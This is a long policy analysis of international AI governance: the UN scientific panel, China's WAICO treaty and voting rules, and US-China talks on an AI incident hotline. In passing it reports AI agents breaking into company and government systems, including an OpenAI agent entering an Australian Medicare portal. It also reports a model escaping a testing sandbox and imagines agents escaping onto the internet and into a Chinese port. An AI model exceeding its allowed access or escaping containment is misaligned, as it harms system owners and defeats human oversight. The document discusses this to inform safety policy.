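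This division of labour makes it easier for a Chinese and an American scientist to sign the same report, since neither has to criticise a government's policy. It also means the panel can document a gap between institutions but cannot propose how to fill it. The members still came close to a proposal when they described the existing venues for discussion between developers, governments and scientists as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", wrote that the world needs more sustained processes, and called a UN platform "one promising option".

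### Is the panel independent?

Rival states will find a scientific panel useful only if neither suspects it of working for the other. During negotiations over the design of the UN's scientific panel on AI, developing countries wanted governments to have more say over its administration and choice of experts, and richer countries resisted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The panel's formal design largely reflects what the richer countries wanted. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not yet shown that it is independent in practice.

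Some of their criticisms concern money and personal interests. The panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on a technology fortune. It does not reveal how much each gave or on what conditions, and it has published no declarations of its members' interests. Its secretariat sits in a UN office with a policy agenda. Tucker and colleagues say none of this proves improper influence, but they want the panel to publish full declarations, exclude members from decisions in which they have a stake, and pool its donations.

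They also object to the science. The panel criticises AI companies for assessing their own products, yet it takes much of its evidence on capabilities from those companies. It is supposed to record disagreement, but the report does not show where the 40 members differed. The members also do not explain why the report gives so much more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harm existing systems do. This emphasis matches the research interests of some of the best-known members.

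For a body that includes rivals, the most serious criticism is that the report hides disagreement. Ressa explained that a group of 40 moves towards the centre, and that the most contested claims needed the most evidence. The resulting text is cautious, but readers in Beijing or Washington cannot tell whether a claim is missing because the evidence is weak or because one group of members objected. On state influence, the panel says it had full discretion over the content of this report, but it has not said whether governments will be able to review later ones, the first of which is due in 2027. Dignum discloses that she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

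Neither China nor the United States is among the donors, so neither can punish the panel by withdrawing money. Working quickly enough is a harder problem for the members. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment and circulates its drafts widely for review. A panel that reports on AI every year has no time for such a long process, but a report that took six years would be out of date when it was published.

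### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Ressa had said that the prescribing would happen in Geneva, where the Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people came. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN member states took part, but *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE, reports 163 country delegations and more than 60 ministers.

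Beforehand, governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Nearly all the governments in the UN represent countries that do not develop frontier AI, so their most immediate worry is being left without it. China has taken up their cause, and its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on "bridging AI divides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). A body in which every country has an equal voice would probably spend much of its time on development, even if it had a mandate for safety.

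The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, who heads a European Commission department, argued for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Most of the governments that made submissions asked for more AI. Their submissions don't support Kratsios's earlier complaint, made in New Delhi, that the Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

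The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement recorded by the Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. They are that AI has great promise as well as risks, that countries have very unequal access to it, that human rights and especially children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. Loss of control is not among the four, although the panel had raised it only days earlier.

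The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last session its mandate covers. The panel's mandate runs until 2029. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion whose participants doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. The participants agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of success.

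### What no common body does

China and the United States do work together on some technical rules. Both belong to the committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, that writes voluntary standards for AI. But no international body that includes both governments performs any of these five functions:

- **Testing frontier models together.** The institutes' network does joint tests without China, and so far mainly to improve its methods.
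- **Collecting reports of incidents.** The OECD has a system for classifying AI incidents, but China is not an OECD member. Even within the United States, California and New York have had to coordinate on what counts as an incident.
- **Sharing research on how to make AI benevolent.** The two scientific reviews assess work that others have published, and neither has laboratories.
- **Setting thresholds or red lines.** The Seoul ministers promised to work on thresholds, but China did not sign, and the later summits dropped the subject.
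- **Checking that members keep their promises.** Every summit declaration is voluntary, and the signatories have appointed nobody to find out whether they follow it.

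## Could the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai be that body?

WAICO could in principle grow into the common body that China and the West lack, since any country may join and one of its four purposes is to deal with the risks of AI. But it was still far from that in early December 2026, when no Western government was known to have joined, its founding agreement was not yet in force, and almost all of its planned work was about giving more countries access to AI.

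### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the same Shanghai conference where Hinton suggested his network of institutes. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented the plan as part of an effort to make AI development open, inclusive and equitable. Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi Jinping took the plan to a summit of Asian and Pacific economies that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that his government was stepping up its preparations by June 2026.

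Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. The text was not yet public when the Hungarian legal scholar András Hárs wrote *WAICO emerges* (2026) two days later, but it is now. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, and the total had reached 38 by mid-August, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

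Signing the agreement commits a country to little until its own authorities ratify it, and the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, Xinhua reported. China was the first of the 38 signatories to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and in early December it was still the only one known to have ratified. Chinese state media had announced the organisation's creation in July, but officials were still preparing it for operation in November.

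### Who has joined

SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, names 37 of the members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts 16 in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. Hárs pointed out that the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every EU member state stayed away from the signing. SESEC doesn't name any of them among the later signatories. No Western government is known to have applied for membership or observer status. The Council, WAICO's governing organ, may admit non-member states and international organisations as observers, but only once the agreement is in force.

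SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's people and land, though their share of the world's population is closer to 40 per cent. But China is the only member whose companies develop AI models near the frontier.

Some large developing countries have also stayed out, including India. Its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, all signed. Hárs attributes India's absence to its hostility towards Pakistan, which is a member, and its interest in European models of regulation. Singapore, one of the more active countries in joint safety testing, did not sign either. Kenya signed and also helped found the network of AI safety institutes. It is the only one of the 37 that belongs to both, so it could share testing methods between them if it has the staff.

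Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks the EU will never be interested in WAICO because it already has its own binding rules in the AI Act. That prediction seems too strong. China also has binding AI rules, and the EU takes part in other international AI bodies while keeping its own laws.

### What the agreement provides

Magliveras has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes:

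- to develop and use AI in a way that puts people first and makes it available to all
- to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI
- to narrow the gap between countries by making AI technology and services more accessible
- to address the risks and effects of AI together, and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy

Article 3 allows the organisation to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and to help members build their own capacity. It also allows the organisation to bring members' strategies, rules and technical standards closer together, encourage joint research and open-source development, support convergence with the UN's work on AI, and cooperate with other international organisations.

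The same article restricts WAICO to civilian AI. The UN's scientific panel has a similar restriction, which makes it easier for rivals to take part together. But the restriction is hard to apply to frontier AI because a hospital and an army can use the same model. If people lost control of a military system, WAICO would probably have no mandate to investigate, even if millions of civilians were using the model that system ran on.

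The organization has only two organs, a Council of its members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual session, taking geographical balance into account, and may set up subsidiary bodies. A member can leave with at least a year's written notice but must still pay what it owes.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale that follows the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council can take into account a country's level of development and ability to pay. It may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if this does not distort the organisation's aims. WAICO may also earn income from cooperative projects. An AI developer could help fund a body that coordinates standards for its products. The Council would have to approve the gift, but it would still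 be a serious conflict of interest for a safety body.

### How many votes it takes

A quorum is two-thirds of all members. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can pass a decision. That phrase usually excludes members that abstain. The table shows how many votes a decision needs when nobody abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
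|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras writes that 13 votes would be enough to carry a decision if WAICO had 29 members. But two-thirds of the 20 members present is 13.3, so it would take 14 votes unless somebody abstained. He also warns that if WAICO starts with three members, a single vote could carry a decision. With two members present, this could happen only if one of them abstained, because one vote out of two is less than two-thirds.

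These rules give no country, including China, a veto. With all 38 members present and voting, any 13 can block a decision. Western governments would need to bring in 20 countries to be able to block the current members, since 38 votes out of 58 is just short of two-thirds. The EU's 27 member states could do this by themselves, but the United States and Britain alone would lose every vote on which the others agreed.

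A government that waits also gives up influence over the details. The agreement leaves the chairperson's powers open, and the Council still has to adopt financial regulations. As soon as two more countries ratify, a Council of three could begin to settle such questions. Later members would need a two-thirds majority or a consensus to change the rules.

### What it could do about safety

None of the functions Magliveras lists expressly includes a task for which China and the United States lack a common body, such as testing frontier models or sharing research on benevolent AI. He also mentions no incident reporting or inspection in his account of the agreement. The closest function is WAICO's work on rules and technical standards, which the Council could decide covers a common method for evaluations, or even thresholds. Joint research could include the kind Hinton wants, and the Council could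 create a safety committee as a subsidiary body without amending the agreement.

China has announced other priorities. Three days after the signing, Xinhua listed three of them: capacity-building, practical cooperation between suppliers and users of AI, and support for the UN. The list did not include the technical and ethical guidelines that Ma had named as the starting point in 2025. Xinhua added that joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development, which leaves room for necessary ones. The report did not explain what those might be, so it is unclear whether they could include a red line that stopped a company from releasing a model.

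WAICO's support for open-source AI could also conflict with safety. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* cites figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face showing that Alibaba's Qwen family of open-weight models passed three billion downloads in six months. If evaluators found that a new model was too dangerous to release with open weights, members would have to restrict the kind of technology that many of them had joined to get, and China would have to hold back one of its most successful exports.

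Even so, WAICO could reduce some risks without any Western members. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Bratislava, argues this in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). She notes that some leading Chinese models have proved easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing as those models spread, users in many countries would benefit. However, making models harder to jailbreak mainly helps against misuse and does much less to prevent loss of control.

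### Influence or a seat at the table?

In a speech, Xi described WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). China says that a few rich countries and companies should not keep AI to themselves, and that poorer countries need help to use it. Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). China also says that WAICO will support the United Nations, although it is not part of the UN system.

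Guterres was friendly but careful. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023, and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. Xinhua presented these remarks as part of a warm reception, but Hárs noted that Guterres never explicitly endorsed WAICO. His words fit both accounts because he explained where WAICO came from without saying whether countries should join it. He also said that a handful of countries cannot govern AI, which is an argument against both Chinese and American dominance.

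WAICO appeals to many developing countries partly because they have no vote in the G7 or the OECD, while in WAICO's Council Lesotho's vote counts as much as China's. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Blablová thinks the main appeal is the prospect of getting AI from China, and that the American government has strengthened that appeal. In the summer of 2026 it changed its mind within weeks about foreign access to Anthropic's best models, so China may look like the more predictable supplier.

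Critics see WAICO as an instrument of Chinese influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that WAICO can matter without replacing any existing body, because it can gradually change what officials and governments regard as good practice by training officials, bringing governments together and setting standards. He fears that this will make state control of information more acceptable, at the expense of human rights. Hárs compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded after Western powers refused to give up their leading positions in the older lenders.

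Blablová is less sure that China created WAICO mainly to set norms. It looks to her mostly like a way to group aid and training that China already provides country by country, and she expects Chinese standards to spread more through Chinese software than through documents. WAICO has not yet made a decision that would show who is right. The readings are compatible, since China may gain supporters at the UN while its partners gain skills and a vote.

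A dispute about a Chinese model would be the harder test for a safety body. Its members would need to believe that a Secretariat in Shanghai could report a dangerous result about a company that the host government supports. Nothing in the voting rules prevents this, and China could not veto it. But members that depend on China for their models, training and data centres would have good reason not to pursue the matter.

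### The American response

The United States launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It aims to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. Its non-binding declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026. Thirty-five countries signed a related American text, the AI Opportunity Statement, in June 2026.

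That month Reuters saw a draft letter from the State Department to those 35 countries. The letter warns them that they will lose their place in the American coalition if they also sign up to China's framework, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). It says, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft was undated, and the State Department had not sent it by mid-August. As *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* points out, the draft warns against "duplicative initiatives" but does not name China or WAICO.

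Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, and its double membership alarmed officials in Washington. It has critical minerals that the United States wants, so expelling it from Pax Silica would weaken the supply chain the group is supposed to protect.

*US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese observers who called the American plan a futile gamble that could split the world's AI industry. China had taken the opposite approach to membership in July, when Xinhua reported that joining WAICO would not affect a country's cooperation with others. China gives up little by being open in this way, since a new organisation needs members and Chinese companies want customers.

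The quarrel is about chips, minerals and markets, but it would also affect work on safety. Six of the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes, including the United States, also founded Pax Silica. If Washington sends the letter and acts on it, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia would risk their place in the American supply chain by joining WAICO to discuss loss of control. They might ask to be observers instead, but it is unclear whether Washington would treat that as joining.

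## What have the United States and China agreed directly?

The American government discourages its partners from joining WAICO, but it has held its own talks with China about AI. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed in writing that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials will meet to discuss AI, and that each side can warn the other about incidents. Each of these three agreements is only a sentence or two long, and the two countries' leaders and ministers have promised more in speeches and interviews.

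### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the two governments' first talks on the subject in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table", with no concrete results. The two governments issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology.

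On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement is not a treaty, and neither side can check whether the other follows it. It also does not cover AI that advises the people who decide, including AI in the warning systems a president depends on when there are only a few minutes to respond to a reported attack.

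The Geneva talks had no successor for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University finds this remarkable given how fast AI developed and how many incidents there were. The leading models mostly answered questions in May 2024, but by the summer of 2026 AI agents were breaking into companies' computers.

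After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that he and Xi had agreed to talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date or agenda. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May summarises the visit under a title about deals for American workers, farmers and industry. *The Straits Times* later reported that the leaders had discussed the dialogue in May but not formalised it, and in July there were still few details.

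### The September talks and the Washington summit

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Their talks were the first official ones on AI under Trump and were part of wider trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls them candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that China had not yet said whether it would accept.

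It accepted within a week. Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own text at the end of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | White House, 25 September | State Council of China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" it |
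| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the technology "super intelligence". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the new name. If Xi did agree, his government did not use the name in its own text, which came out within a day. The American and Chinese texts probably mean the same technology. But most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that surpasses people, so a lawyer could argue that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a power company is not an "SI incident". Officials who have to decide quickly whether to send a warning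 would need one definition.

The texts agree on nearly everything else, partly because they contain so little. Neither mentions loss of control, the danger on which Hinton based his case for cooperation. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi spoke during the visit of keeping AI under human control, and that China's account of his meeting with Trump mentions jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

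The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, interprets the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations more stable than personal diplomacy can. There was little sign of this yet for AI, because neither government had named anyone to run the AI channel, although a new Board of Trade had begun work that week.

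### What happened in November

Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping the technology subject to human judgement. Neither subject appears in the September texts. Such an exchange would give American and Chinese evaluators an official reason to compare methods.

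The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that a separate session had taken place. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November may have replaced it, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

Most of what the public knows about the Shenzhen meeting comes from remarks rather than documents. In China's account, Xi demanded that AI stay "always under human control". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC a day later that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human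 control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement.

Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, and the second might not. Neither version makes clear whether an officer who approves an AI-generated list of a thousand targets counts as involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but the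 Lima statement is in writing.

In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). Trump was therefore willing to discuss guardrails with China but not to accept rules from a wider group. The two leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

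### How would an incident channel work?

Suppose that an American company is testing AI agents that can find flaws in software. Some of them get onto the internet and into the computers that run a Chinese port. The port's engineers see an intrusion from American addresses and have no way to tell an accident from an attack. At a time of such deep mistrust, an incident of this kind could easily look like deliberate escalation, as Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has warned. With a working channel, the response might go like this:

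1. The company notices that the agents are missing and tells an American agency.
2. The agency decides whether the case meets the agreed definition of an incident.
3. An official calls a named counterpart in China, says that nobody ordered the intrusion, and passes on the addresses and accounts that the agents are using.
4. The Chinese official alerts the port and reports what its engineers find.
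5. Experts from both sides later go over what happened.

Sun Chenghao, another researcher at Tsinghua, says that designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He made the point in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), published before China accepted the proposal. The governments have since publicly settled almost none of these details.

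| Question | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and threats to national security, but there is no list or threshold |
| Who calls whom? | Not announced |
| How soon? | Bessent wants prompt warnings, but there is no deadline |
| What must the caller reveal? | Not announced |
| What happens after a warning? | Not announced |

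The definition will determine how often anyone uses the channel. The escape in the example would probably qualify because it affects the other country. It is less clear whether a company should report a model that escapes from a test environment but does no damage, or a criminal who uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank. A low threshold would produce so many warnings that officials might stop reading them, but a high one would exclude the near misses that could teach both sides the most.

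An American official cannot warn China about an incident that the company has not reported to Washington, so the speed of a warning depends first on the company. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposal lacked any role for the private sector.

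The caller will also want to withhold some information. The port needs to know which flaw the agents used so that it can fix it. But American ports may run the same software, and if Washington describes the flaw before they have fixed it, China learns how to get into them. The caller could share the addresses and accounts at once and the flaw a few days later, when its own systems are safe. It would not need to reveal how the model works. The person who answers has reason to doubt the warning, because a government that had attacked the port itself could use the channel to blame a runaway AI. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim had noticed anything, or with logs of what the agents did.

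Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent arrangement to settle such matters in advance. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notification and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Their expertise would fill a gap in the present talks, which a finance minister and a vice-premier responsible for the economy have led. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

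### What earlier hotlines achieved

Some observers have compared the AI channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. During the crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his telegrams by messenger and, according to Lawfare, later recalled praying that the man would not stop on the way. The hotline was a teleprinter rather than a telephone, so both sides had a written text and time to translate it.

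Leaders used the hotline in several crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Washington told Moscow over the hotline that it was sending aircraft only to investigate. An AI channel would likewise let one side explain something that looks hostile before the other reacts.

The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not oblige either country to use the line. It was not until 1971 that they promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and lead to war. The September 2026 texts are closer to the 1963 agreement, because they provide for a line but do not require either country to call. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published soon after the Geneva talks, argues that the United States and China should not wait for AI's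 equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis before building a hotline.

American experience with Chinese hotlines is worse. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and officials in Washington could not reach their counterparts in Beijing. In February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister. The two ministries had had a telephone link since 2008, and it was working, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

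Political disputes have interrupted even regular meetings. Godek and Elmgren base their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last if they are regular and narrow in scope and both sides find them useful. But China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI channel would be more reliable if technical staff could send a warning without a political leader's approval, and if they practised doing so when nothing was wrong.

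### Are two-power talks a first step to a wider body?

Two governments can agree more easily than a hundred, and the United States and China have jurisdiction over most frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests starting with a working group that shares information, which requires little of either government, and building up to closer technical and political cooperation. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also calls for the two governments to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Other countries could later use such definitions.

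Observers disagree about how much trust this requires. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides trusted each other. Sun thinks an alert system requires only that both countries recognize they are vulnerable. The earlier hotlines support Sun's view, since Washington and Moscow built theirs when they trusted each other very little. Chen is more likely to be right about anything that exposes a country's secrets, such as a detailed comparison of how each side tests its models.

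One American argument for the talks could make that trust harder to build. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said the talks would give the United States "visibility into where China is going". She also asked how Washington could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can also read it. Asia Times (2026) reported that even before the September talks, Chinese state media and commentators were saying the Americans wanted to talk only because they feared losing the race.

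A two-power agreement has grown into a wider one before. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves in the 1960s, then presented it to other countries, and nearly every state has since joined. India has never signed, because the treaty lets the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them. India now has nuclear weapons of its own. An AI agreement that Washington and Beijing wrote for themselves could meet the same objection from India and other countries that hope to build frontier models.

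Countries outside the talks can also be harmed. The September texts provide only for warnings between the United States and China, so they would not have helped Australia. The same problem arose in 1986, when radioactive fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden before the Soviet Union had disclosed the explosion. Within months, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify any country that its nuclear accident might affect.

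Other countries also have something to contribute. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Kimi K3 when the model got past its sandbox, so a channel only between the United States and China would leave out a likely source of warnings. The EU's AI Act already binds American and Chinese companies that want to sell there, and the regulator that Canada's AI minister suggested would have wider powers than anything in the US-China talks. If the two governments consult only each other, they could settle on weaker standards than Europe or Canada would accept, then tell other countries that the matter is closed.

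The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent says the relationship between the two presidents now defines relations between their countries. The same negotiators handle the AI talks and disputes over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, and in September the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily collapse too. A body with more members would be more likely to keep meeting during such a dispute.

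People can support the talks and still want a wider body. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that nothing can replace direct contact between the two governments, even if it is modest at first. This seems right for an emergency, when a warning has to reach someone with the authority to hold back a response, but it is a weaker argument for letting the two governments write the rules. Both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at the G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*, so they can endorse a text on technology in a group that includes Canada, India and the EU. But the September agreements contain nothing about admitting other countries to the dialogue or passing warnings on to them. China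 would probably want any expansion to go through the UN or WAICO, and the Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI altogether.

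## What are the strongest objections to including China?

In October 2023, before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, former British prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security. Sunak kept the invitation because he thought a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

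### Censorship and weaker standards

Truss feared that including China would make its use of AI for state control look respectable. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, cites press reports that the Communist Party uses AI to tighten censorship and that local police have "predictive policing" tools. Shultz still wants the United States to work with China on safety.

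A narrow mandate would answer much of this. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and other members could work with it on counting nuclear fuel without approving of its prisons. A body that studied only loss of control over AI would have no say over what citizens may read or write.

The training that teaches a model to refuse to help with a bomb can also teach it to refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Better ways to make models obey their developers would therefore be useful to a state that gives those developers orders. But Chinese companies already censor their models, so new research would probably add little, and they could read it anyway if Western scientists published it.

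Including China might also weaken the standards themselves. The summits offer some evidence for this, since China did not sign the only declaration that dealt with thresholds in any detail. But a common standard would need Washington's agreement as well as Beijing's, and Washington's may be harder to get because President Trump rejects global regulation of AI.

### Would China keep its word?

People who expect China to sign an AI agreement and ignore it can cite a 2015 agreement on hacking. In September of that year, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that their governments would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but in November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

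However, a government benefits from stealing a design, whereas it would be among the victims if it let an AI escape its control. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party is so concerned with control that it has little reason to let autonomous machines run wild. This answers the objection better for shared safety research than for a slowdown, because a country that cheated on a slowdown could take the lead.

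China has also broken a promise and then corrected itself. It had agreed to stop making the gas CFC-11 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and a year later they traced about half of the rise to eastern China. The government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell sharply. Outsiders could detect this breach by sampling the air, but they can't detect AI training that way.

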